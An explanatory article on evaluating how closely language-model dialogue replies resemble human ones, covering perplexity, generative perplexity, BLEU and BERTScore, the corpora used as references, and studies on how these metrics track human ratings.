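# Measuring whether language-model dialogue resembles human conversation: perplexity, overlap scores, distribution metrics and why they disagree

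## What is compared when a model's talk is set against human talk

A language model is a program that continues text, so it can write the next turn in a conversation. To measure how closely such turns resemble human ones, researchers usually start with a recorded conversation. They cut the recording just before somebody's turn, have the model write that turn, and compare it with what the person said. Researchers have devised several measures, which differ in exactly what they compare, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite order.

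Most interest in this comparison comes from people who want a model to stand in for a person. Developers need to test chatbots in long conversations, and recruiting people for every test is expensive, so many use a user simulator, a model that plays the human side. The simulated conversations can also be used to train other models. Social scientists have begun to use models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) lists further uses: practice patients for psychiatrists, forecasts of how a population will respond to a policy, and simulated pupils for trying out a curriculum.

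How human a reply sounds and how good it is are separate qualities, and people who compare a model's talk with human talk are interested in the first. Developers train chatbots to give exhaustive, well-organised answers without grammatical errors, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) observes that people who write to chatbots put in partial effort, phrase things oddly and add missing details later. Sounding human also doesn't make a user simulator fit for its job. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated user who sounds natural while approving broken work.

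### Cutting a conversation into context and next turn

The earlier turns are the *context*, the turn the model writes is its *reply*, and the turn the person actually produced is the *reference*. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) gives an example from a corpus of trip-planning conversations. Someone planning a family outing asks whether a venue with live music would suit the family and is told that it probably would. In the reference, the person accepts the venue, says there is time for only two more places, and names one of them. One model instead asks whether there is a place to park, and another version of the same model asks about vegetarian and vegan meals. Both questions are sensible, since parking and vegan food were on the trip's wish list, but neither has much in common with the reference.

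The model receives the same context that the person had, so a difference between its reply and the reference cannot be due to the partner having said something different. However, the test covers only a single turn. If a simulated user keeps talking to a live partner, the partner will soon write something that is not in the recording. Zhou and colleagues point out that from then on, the recorded turns no longer determine the right reply.

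Researchers divided the recordings in different ways. Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution and Alignment*, slid a ten-turn window along each conversation and used the first nine turns as context and the tenth as the reference. For most of their corpora, Kang and colleagues took only the last human turn of each conversation.

### The model as a distribution over replies

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) use this product in *DialoGPT*, a paper about a model of the same name that they trained on Reddit discussions. With $c$ for the context and $u_1, \dots, u_N$ for the tokens of the reply $u$, it reads

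$$p(u \mid c) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(u_n \mid c, u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}).$$

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, including replies it never writes. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens in sequence, so a reply whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.04. When the last token marks the end of the turn, this product reflects the reply's length as well as its wording.

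Human talk can also be described as a distribution, which Kang and colleagues write as $p^*(u \mid c)$, the probability that people would say $u$ in context $c$. The ideal simulator is a model whose distribution equals $p^*$. Nobody can observe $p^*$ directly, because each conversation happens once and its recording holds only one sample of what could have followed. Reddit is a partial exception, since a single comment often attracts several replies. This let Zhang and colleagues test their model on 2,208 contexts with five reference replies each, and they held back a sixth human reply to see how a person would score.

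To get a reply from the model, a program has to *sample*. In plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, the program draws the first token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, has the model compute new probabilities, and draws again until the turn ends. Molnar and colleagues chose this method because it represents the model's distribution without bias. They drew five replies for each context because many next turns can fit the same context. Kang and colleagues drew eight.

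Many systems distort the probabilities before drawing. The commonest adjustment is the *temperature* $T$, which replaces each token's probability $p_i$ by

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At $T = 0.5$, three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token becomes likelier and the replies become more uniform. Another setting, top-p, keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed to reach a total probability of $p$, so at $p = 1$ it drops none. These settings alone can make two sets of replies from the same model differ a good deal.

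Limits on reply length also affect the comparison. Molnar and colleagues stopped every model reply at 64 tokens. In their telephone corpus, 95% of human turns are shorter than that, and the rest are at least as long as the longest reply the models were allowed.

### Base models, fine-tuned models and assistants

A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. People wrote most of that text, which gives some reason to expect the model's probabilities to approximate what a person would write next. However, Molnar and colleagues describe the text as mostly fluent monologue, with little variety in its dialogue.

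*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Zhang and colleagues made DialoGPT by fine-tuning GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, on Reddit exchanges. Molnar and colleagues fine-tuned small models on transcripts of speech. Naous and colleagues used logs of chatbot conversations but trained the model to write the user's turns, the opposite of what chatbot developers do.

An *instruction-tuned model*, such as a public chatbot, is one that developers have trained further to follow requests and behave as a helpful assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the data for this stage as curated for helpful, polished and structured responses, a much narrower range of text than the web. After this training, the model's probabilities reflect what a good assistant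 would write rather than what a person would write.

Base models and instruction-tuned models also need different prompts. Kang and colleagues gave base models the bare transcript, ending with the next speaker's label, and cut off the output where another speaker's label appeared. They told instruction-tuned models to continue the conversation as the user and output only that turn. They compared each base model with its own instruction-tuned version, and write that this isolates the effect of instruction tuning. It nearly does, but some of the difference could come from the change in prompt.

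### The human side: six sources

A comparison needs to specify which human talk it uses as carefully as it specifies the model. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, define human-likeness relative to a *register*, the variety of language that belongs to a situation, such as news reporting or casual conversation. They found that the model closest to people changed from one register to another. Commonly used collections of conversation differ from each other at least as much as registers do, so a score always measures resemblance to a particular collection.

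Switchboard is a corpus of American telephone conversations from 1990 and 1991. According to Godfrey and Holliman's *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (1993), an automatic operator paired speakers from a pool of 543 people and gave each pair one of about 70 topics. No pair talked twice. The full corpus has about 2,400 calls, of which 1,155 have labels for the function of each utterance. Molnar and colleagues also worked with 1,155 dialogues. The number of utterances in a call depends on how an utterance is defined. Godfrey and Holliman report 205,000 utterances for the labelled calls, or about 178 per call. Molnar and colleagues, who start a new utterance only when the speaker changes, count about 87 per call.

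In the Map Task, one speaker has a route drawn on a map and guides a partner, who must reproduce it on a map without the route. Neither can see the other's map, and some of the landmarks differ. The HCRC Map Task corpus contains 128 such dialogues among 64 Glasgow students, transcribed with hesitations, false starts and interruptions left in. Its vocabulary is smaller and its turns are shorter than those in Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations. Molnar and colleagues count 1,882 distinct words in the Map Task and 19,927 in Switchboard, with average turns of 8.4 and 14.6 words. The standard deviation of turn length in Switchboard is larger than the mean, as one would expect when one caller tells a story and the other says "uh-huh".

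The turns in DailyDialog also average 14.6 tokens, but the corpus has little else in common with Switchboard. Li, Su and colleagues (2017), in *DailyDialog*, collected 13,118 short dialogues from websites where learners practise English, and ran a spelling corrector over them. They prefer this material to social media because it is cleaner and more formal, and to Switchboard because each dialogue keeps to one topic and ends after about eight turns. But the dialogues are invented, and these same qualities are drawbacks for anyone who wants to know how people really talk.

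Reddit threads are real exchanges, but they are public, written and spread over hours or days. Because threads branch, Zhang and colleagues treated each path from the opening post to a final comment as one conversation, which gave them 147 million training examples. They discarded examples with web links or more than 200 words, offensive replies, and the blandest replies, which were about 1% of the data. Kang and colleagues kept only turns that belonged to an exchange between two people. Choices like these shape the human talk that a model's output is compared with.

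In the last two sources, people write to chatbots. The human user's turns are the references, and the model under test has to play the user. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and published about 1.04 million of them. User turns average 296 tokens, with a standard deviation above 1,600, so a few very long messages pull the average up. Some of the data is not ordinary conversation. Naous and colleagues removed about a fifth of the English part as near-duplicates. A later, larger release has large spikes in daily traffic, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity.

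PRISM is smaller and more controlled than WildChat. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about personal values and two about something controversial, and instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. Its users are therefore more argumentative than most, and they are reacting to unusually short answers. Naous and colleagues trained their model on WildChat and also tested it on PRISM, to see whether it had learned something about users in general.

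### Four questions behind "human-like"

Researchers who build simulators have started to score different kinds of resemblance separately. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has a language model give each reply three ratings: whether it could pass as the real user's, whether it has the same content as the real reply, and whether it fits this user and conversation. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the patterns of a whole population of simulated users from faithfulness to one user's goals, limits and manner. For replies to a fixed context, "human-like" can mean four things.

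One comparison measures how well the model predicts what people said. The model doesn't write anything. The researcher gives it the context and the reference reply and records the probability it assigns to that reply, which perplexity converts into a score. A model can predict well and still write badly. If a researcher altered a good predictor so that one reply in ten was gibberish, every human reply would keep at least nine tenths of its former probability. The score would hardly change, but a user would notice the gibberish within minutes.

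BLEU and BERTScore measure how close the model's reply is to the one the person gave, BLEU by shared word sequences and BERTScore by similarity of meaning. But most contexts allow many good replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example "I would like to report a break-in", which several people answered differently but appropriately. Another answer, just as apt, could score badly against any one of theirs.

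Measures such as MAUVE pool a model's replies from many contexts and compare them with the pooled human references, so no reply has to match its own reference. A model that gives the same safe answer everywhere rightly scores poorly. But pooling discards the link between reply and context. For example, randomly reassigning the human replies to the wrong conversations would make the conversations incoherent but leave the pool unchanged.

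One comparison is whether a model's replies relate to earlier turns as human replies do. Speakers pick up each other's words and phrases. Molnar and colleagues measure how much of a turn repeats an earlier one, how far back the earlier turn lies, and which speaker produced it. The target is the human rate of repetition, so a model can miss it by repeating too little as well as too much, whereas developers of language models have usually treated repetition as a fault and tried to suppress it.

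## Perplexity: how well a model predicts what people said

Perplexity dates from speech recognition research in the 1970s. To compute it, the researcher averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the reference's tokens, flips the sign and takes the exponential. For a reference with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_T$ in context $c$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(u_t \mid c, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})\right).$$

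The three tokens in the earlier example reply had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.92, which average 1.07. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, 2.9. The model did as well as if it had faced 2.9 equally likely options at every step. A perfect predictor would score 1. In a short reply, one badly predicted token can raise the perplexity a lot. If the middle token had a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the perplexity would be 13.6.

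To score a whole corpus, Kang and colleagues add up the logarithms for all the replies and divide by the total number of tokens, so a 300-token message counts as much as a hundred three-token replies. In a collection like WildChat, where a few user messages are very long, the score may depend mostly on those messages.

### Why a low perplexity is compatible with nonsense

The average that perplexity is built on has two parts. If people's replies follow the distribution $p^*$ and the model's distribution is $p$, then over many human replies

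$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim p^*}\left[-\ln p(u \mid c)\right] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_u p^*(u \mid c)\,\ln\frac{p^*(u \mid c)}{p(u \mid c)}.$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of human replies, or how unpredictable people are even to someone who knows their habits perfectly. It is the same for every model. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting people with the wrong distribution. So among models that split the text into the same tokens, the one with the lowest perplexity also has the smallest KL divergence from human to model. Base models learn by minimising this same quantity on their training text.

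The order of the two distributions matters because the formula weights each reply's contribution by how often *people* say it. Replies that people never give have zero weight, however often the model would produce them. They hurt the score only indirectly, by using up probability that the model could have given to human replies.

Suppose people answer a question with A half the time and B half the time. One model outputs A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. Another outputs A 25% of the time, B 25%, and gibberish the other 50%. The KL divergence from human to model is 2.76 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, so perplexity favours the second even though half its answers are gibberish. The KL divergence from model to human is 0.69 for the first and infinite for the second, because the second outputs answers that people never give.

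Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) illustrate the same effect in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. They fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data in separate clumps. Minimising the KL divergence from data to model gave a wide bell that covered every clump and the empty space between them. Minimising either of two other distance measures gave a narrow bell that covered only one clump.

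They also repeat an argument that shows how far this can go. Take a good model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that produces only noise. Build a third model that uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ 99% of the time. For any human reply $u$,

$$\ln\left[0.01\,p(u) + 0.99\,q(u)\right] \;\ge\; \ln p(u) - \ln 100,$$

so the mixture loses at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm), on the entire reply. Theis and colleagues had images in mind, where the scores of competing models can differ by thousands of nats. A conversational turn is much shorter, but the loss is still small. Spread over 15 tokens, 4.6 nats come to 0.31 per token, which multiplies perplexity by 1.36. A model with a perplexity of 12 would rise to 16.3 at most, and 99 of every 100 replies it wrote would be noise.

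The mixture incurs nearly all of this penalty on the first token or two. Suppose the noise is a random draw from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the good model gives the first human token a probability of 1 in 12. The mixture starts out at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of noise. After one human token, the odds are about 42 to 1 in favour of the good model, and from then on the mixture predicts almost exactly as the good model does. When the mixture writes its own replies, however, it has no human tokens to shift the odds away from noise.

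The argument weakens as turns get shorter. At the Map Task's average of 8.4 words per turn, counting one token per word, the same mixture could raise a perplexity of 12 to about 21. Nobody would build such a model, but a more ordinary fault has a similar effect. Suppose that at every step a model gives a tenth of its probability to tokens that no person would use there. Every human token keeps nine tenths of its former probability, so perplexity rises from 12 to only 13.3. Yet only about one in five of the model's 15-token replies would be free of such tokens.

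A model can also write human sentences and have a poor perplexity. Theis and colleagues describe a lookup table that stores training examples and returns them. A chatbot built this way would reply only in sentences that people wrote, but it would give zero probability to nearly every new human reply, so its perplexity would be infinite. If 1% of its replies came from a good model instead, its log loss would be at most 4.6 nats per reply higher than the good model's. The same is true of a mixture of 99% noise and 1% good model, so two models could both have perplexities of around 16 while one writes mostly noise and the other mostly human sentences. Perplexity is still a good measure of prediction, since the noisy mixture does predict people well, but it can't replace reading what the model writes.

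### Tokenizers, prompts and speaker labels

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same reply a total log-probability of −30 nats. If one tokenizer cuts the reply into 12 tokens and the other into 15, the perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4, although the predictions are equally good. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, report a perplexity of 25.6 on Reddit text for a small model with a vocabulary of 55,000 tokens and 13.3 for a larger model with a vocabulary of 8,000, but warn that the two figures aren't comparable. A smaller vocabulary generally means more tokens that are each easier to predict, so some of that gap comes from the tokenizers rather than the quality of the models. Averaging over words or characters instead of tokens removes the problem,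 but many papers don't do this.

Perplexity also depends on the text before the reply. In the trip-planning conversations that Kang and colleagues used, the models' input included the user's private list of wishes, one of which was to visit the Liberty Memorial. In the reference, the user asks to go there. Without the list, the name would be far harder to predict, so the same model would have a higher perplexity on the same words.

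Speaker labels have a smaller effect of this kind. The label at the end of a base model's prompt showed who would speak next, and on Reddit it gave the username and marked the person who had started the thread. Without the label, a model would also have to allow for other speakers. If the researcher doesn't score the token that ends the turn, perplexity doesn't measure how well the model predicts when people stop talking. Perplexities from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same corpus.

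Perplexity does not depend on how replies are sampled, because it comes from the model's probabilities before anyone changes the temperature or picks the best of several candidates. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, count this as a weakness, since users see only the finished replies.

### Generative perplexity, where lower is not more human

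Some researchers have the model under test write text, then use a second model, often GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of that text. This measure, called *generative perplexity*, averages over the model's text instead of human text, so it depends on what the model writes, and gibberish usually scores badly. That appears to address the noise problem, but variety also raises the score. If $p$ is the model under test and $r$ the scoring model, the logarithm of generative perplexity is $H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$, which is smallest when the model always writes the one text to which $r$ assigns the highest probability.

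*Please Make it Sound like Human* (Paneru, 2026) shows why lower perplexity does not always mean more human-like text. Paneru fine-tuned three models to rewrite AI-written prose so that it would read as if a person had written it, and scored the results with GPT-2. The human originals had a perplexity of 23.69, while the rewrites by Mistral-7B, the largest of the three models, had 9.03. Mistral-7B's text was much more predictable than the human text, so the usual rule that lower is better would wrongly rank it above the originals. Its rewrites were also longer, at 78 words per passage compared with 51 in the originals, and used a narrower range of words.

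The sensible target is the human perplexity rather than the lowest possible one, but even matching it is weak evidence that a model writes like a person. The two other models, both versions of an older model called BART, scored 26.69 and 27.15, close to the human figure. Paneru reports that the closer of the two had only a ten-step trial run of training, but it was further from human writing than the fully trained version on most of the stylistic features Paneru measured. Paneru used no human raters, so we don't know which rewrites readers would have taken for human.

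Repetition is the most common way to get a low perplexity. In a small set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions and a very plain text had the two lowest perplexities. A well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place had the highest. People often put words in unexpected places, and a short turn has few other words to bring the average down.

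A better scoring model may not make perplexity a more reliable measure of quality. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compares two models using both GPT-2 and the much newer Qwen3-8B as scorers, and their scores agreed almost perfectly. In one of the eight comparisons, one model had a 4.6-fold advantage in perplexity with both scorers, but its text was judged no better than the other's. That model tended to repeat chunks of sensible sentences.

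In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) eliminated scorer error by building an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before. They based the probabilities on how often one token follows another in a large collection of web text. Since these probabilities define the language, a scorer that uses them is exactly right. They then tested several methods that diffusion language models use to write text many tokens at a time. One method, run in few steps, produced sequences that scored very well under the true probabilities. But the sequences were far less varied than the language, and tokens followed one another at quite different rates. The problem is therefore in the measure itself, and a better scorer will not fix it.

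### Comparing human text with the model's own samples

Kang and colleagues computed each model's perplexity on the human reference replies and on one randomly chosen sample of the model's own output per context. Comparing the two is more informative than either perplexity alone. If a model's distribution were the same as people's, the human replies and the model's samples would be draws from one distribution, and both should be equally predictable to the model on average.

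On Reddit, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 32.2 on human replies and 2.8 on its own. It wrote in a narrow style that it could predict easily, and the human replies fell well outside that style. Some gap in this direction is normal. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) also finds that human writing generally gets a higher perplexity than the model's own, and advises comparing such figures with each model's own baseline, not across models.

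Kang and colleagues describe their base models as close to parity. That overstates the result for Mistral-24B-Base, which had a perplexity of 10.7 on human replies and 17.2 on its own. The gap is reversed here, with the model's samples *less* predictable than what people wrote. One would expect this from a model that covers human replies well but also gives some probability to things people don't say, a fault that barely affects ordinary perplexity. Comparing the two perplexities would also expose the noise mixture, whose perplexity would be about 16 on human replies and in the tens of thousands on its own samples.

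Human replies and a model's own replies can have equal perplexity even if the model doesn't talk like people. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 1,000 replies, but people only ever use ten of them. Every reply, whether from a person or the model, then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the two perplexities match, even though no person would give 99% of the model's replies. The model's replies also have to come from its unaltered distribution, because a lower temperature makes them more predictable and can create a gap between the scores or hide one.

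### Does perplexity track human ratings?

Perplexity has been used to develop chatbots, which may be reasonable even though a model with low perplexity can give bad replies. The argument about mixtures shows only that such models are possible. Real models are trained in similar ways on similar data, and among them better prediction could well go with better replies.

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They trained many versions of Meena, a Google chatbot, using two architectures and varying the number of layers and training steps. Crowd workers chatted with each version and judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know", for example, often makes sense but is rarely specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the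 average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions of the model ($R^2 = 0.93$). A separate test on 1,477 fixed contexts gave almost the same figure. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lowering perplexity further might be enough to reach the human score, though they didn't know whether the trend would continue.

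The correlation is impressive, but the conditions favoured it. All the versions were trained on the same data with much the same objective, and all produced replies by drawing 20 candidates and keeping the most probable one. That step discards most of the unlikely replies, which perplexity does not capture. When the team then added a filter and tuned the way replies were drawn, SSA rose from 72% to 79%, although neither change affects how well the model predicts human text.

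An earlier competition, ConvAI2, is often cited as a counterexample. Teams built chatbots that got to know a stranger while playing an assigned character. Hugging Face's entry had a perplexity of 16.28 on the hidden test set, and the next best reported figure was 29.01. But human partners enjoyed another entry, Lost in Conversation, more, rating it 3.11 on a four-point scale against 2.68 for Hugging Face's. Dinan and colleagues found that the Hugging Face bot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations it opened 107 replies with a question word, while people did so 12 times. Any one of those questions might be a likely reply, and the excess only shows up over a whole conversation. Perplexity cannot detect it because it scores each turn after a human-written context.

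However, ConvAI2 is weak evidence against a correlation between perplexity and ratings. The winning team has no recorded perplexity, so we can't tell whether it predicted worse than the others. Among the four finalists with a recorded perplexity, the team with the lowest perplexity had the highest rating, and the team with the highest perplexity had the lowest rating. Dinan and colleagues say there was too little data to measure a correlation.

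The stronger counterexamples come from Facebook's BlenderBot, which Roller and colleagues built. Their model with 9.4 billion parameters predicted human replies slightly better than the one with 2.7 billion, with average perplexities of 8.6 and 9.0 after fine-tuning. But when people compared the two directly, 56% preferred the smaller one for a long conversation. The two did about equally well against Meena when people judged which speaker sounded more human, winning 66% and 65% of comparisons. The differences in perplexity and in human judgments are both small, so these results mostly show that a slight lead in perplexity is a poor guide to which model people will prefer.

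Roller and colleagues generated replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter model with and without a minimum length. Judges found it more human than Meena in 65% of comparisons with the minimum and 46% without it, although the model and its perplexity were the same. The review *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) accepts that perplexity follows human ratings closely within one class of models, and that changing how replies are generated can shift the ratings without changing perplexity.

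Nobody seems to have repeated the Meena experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, which differ from one another much more than the versions of Meena did. The closest recent studies score text that models wrote, so they provide evidence about generative perplexity but don't test the 2020 claim. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies systems that listen and talk at the same time and sometimes break down into gibberish. Across 2,750 stretches of transcribed speech, the perplexities of gibberish and readable speech overlapped under three scoring models, and some gibberish scored better than typical readable speech.

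*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent relation between perplexity and ratings, but the same language model computed the perplexities and gave the ratings. It rated more predictable text higher on all 11 qualities, including originality and novelty, where one would expect such text to do worse.

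## Overlap scores: how close a reply is to the one a person gave

Overlap scores measure how much a model's reply has in common with the reference, the reply a person gave. Unlike perplexity, they require the model to generate a reply. Researchers first validated the two scores explained here, BLEU and BERTScore, on translation. Unlike good translations of a sentence, which must mean the same thing, good replies in a conversation can mean opposite things.

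### BLEU: shared word sequences

Papineni and colleagues devised BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation. It counts *n-grams*, or runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$, usually from one to four, it calculates the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, a rule called clipping. If the reference is "Sure, what time?" and a model replies "what what what", only one of the three words counts.

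Researchers add up the matches over all replies in the test set and divide by the total number of n-grams in those replies, which gives a precision $p_n$. BLEU is the geometric mean of these precisions, multiplied by a *brevity penalty* (BP):

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \ge r\\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c < r.\end{cases}$$

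Here $c$ is the total length of the replies and $r$ the total length of the references. Without the penalty, a model could get high precision by writing only a few words that were likely to be in the reference. When Molnar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Switchboard telephone calls, its replies came out 0.588 times as long as the human ones. So $r/c$ is 1.70, and the penalty is $\exp(-0.70)$, or 0.496. The model's BLEU was 0.010 and would have been about 0.020 without the penalty. Long replies get no penalty, but each extra word that isn't in the reference lowers the precision.

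BLEU works poorly on short turns. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of scores for sequences of one to four words, so it is zero if any of those scores is zero. A three-word reference has no four-word sequence to match, so the turn scores zero whatever the model writes. Many programs avoid these zeros by adding a small constant, which is called smoothing.

### BERTScore: similar words instead of identical ones

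BLEU gives no credit for paraphrase. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. BERTScore instead runs the reply and the reference through a language model, which turns each token into an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is at most 1.

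Each reply token is then matched to the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Recall goes the other way and averages, over the reference's tokens, the similarity to the nearest token in the reply. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the embeddings of the reference $x$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ for those of the reply $y$, all scaled to length 1,

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

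Suppose somebody asks a friend for a lift from the station, and the friend answers "Sure, what time?" One model replies "What time?" Another replies "Sure, what time does your train get in? I can wait outside the main entrance." To keep the arithmetic simple, we give identical words a similarity of 1 and every other best match 0.4. BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Reply | Words | BLEU-2 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
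|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What time?" | 2 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The long reply | 15 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The short reply scores higher on precision because every word in it is also in the reference. The long reply scores higher on recall because it contains every word the person said, plus twelve others. The short reply also scores higher on F1 and BLEU here. Precision and recall also disagree for real models. On Switchboard, Molnar and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 had the highest precision, with replies averaging 8.8 words. Fine-tuned OPT, a model of about the same size from Meta, averaged 12.6 words and had the highest recall and F1. If a paper reports only precision, recall or F1, its ranking of models may therefore reflect reply length.

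"Precision" and "recall" have different meanings when researchers compare whole sets of replies. Precision is then roughly the share of a model's replies that resemble anything people say, and recall is the share of human replies that resemble anything the model says. A model that always answered "yeah" could have high precision and very low recall, even if "yeah" exactly matched the reference in a particular conversation.

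Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. Before fine-tuning, DialoGPT did very poorly on Switchboard, with a perplexity of 6,935 and a BLEU of 0.000, yet its BERTScore F1 was 0.656, compared with 0.733 for the best model. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest averaging the score over a million pairs of random sentences to get a baseline $b$, then reporting $(F_1 - b)/(1 - b)$. This rescaling makes the differences between models easier to read without changing their ranking.

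### One context, many good replies

*BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT* tested the score on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, where it agreed with human judges better than earlier scores did. In both tasks, the source sentence or picture largely determines what a good answer has to say, while a conversation allows a much wider range of good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while the model's reply agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. The model's reply is sensible but has a BLEU of zero. Better embeddings can't fix this, because the reply means something different from the reference.

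To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical-support chats, and gave each context five candidate replies. Computer science volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is the same.

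BLEU-2 had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. No score tested, including several based on word embeddings, had a significant correlation on Ubuntu. The volunteers agreed closely with one another, with the average ratings of two random halves of the group correlating at about 0.95. BLEU-4 was nearly zero for all but four replies, and it correlated with the ratings only because smoothing let shorter matches count towards the score.

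Even the 0.36 agreement came partly from words that carry little meaning. It fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the". BLEU-2 scores also depended on length. Replies within about six words of the reference's length averaged 0.074, and the others 0.042, though people rated the two groups almost equally.

The study led many researchers to distrust overlap scores, but it was small and measured whether replies were appropriate, not whether they seemed human. People had written four of the five candidate replies for each context, including one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, which would sound human but usually make no sense in that context. The study therefore shows that overlap is a poor guide to whether a single reply fits its context, but it provides little evidence about whether overlap can distinguish human-sounding replies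 from artificial ones.

### More references, and a human reply to compare with

One remedy is to collect more than one reference. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, had crowd workers write four new replies for each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog, the corpus of invented practice dialogues. They scored each model reply against whichever reference it resembled most. In one example, a diner asks for the check and the model's reply is a promise to fetch it. Raters gave this reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 against the original reference, which was a question about how the meal had been. With the extra references, the score rose to 0.33.

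They also scored a new human reply as if another model had written it. Against the single original reference, its BLEU-2 was 0.051, lower than three of the four models, which scored 0.052, 0.060 and 0.066. Against several references, the human reply scored 0.164 and the best model scored 0.106. Some of the human reply's large improvement probably came from being compared with other replies by the same person, since each worker wrote four replies to a conversation.

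Adding more reference replies raised BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.03 to 0.21, but no score's correlation exceeded 0.28. Two embedding-based scores still rated a model slightly above the human reply. One of them, greedy matching, works much like BERTScore but gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. The benefit levelled off at around eight references, so collecting dozens would probably not bring the scores into line with human ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more references for open questions such as "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?"

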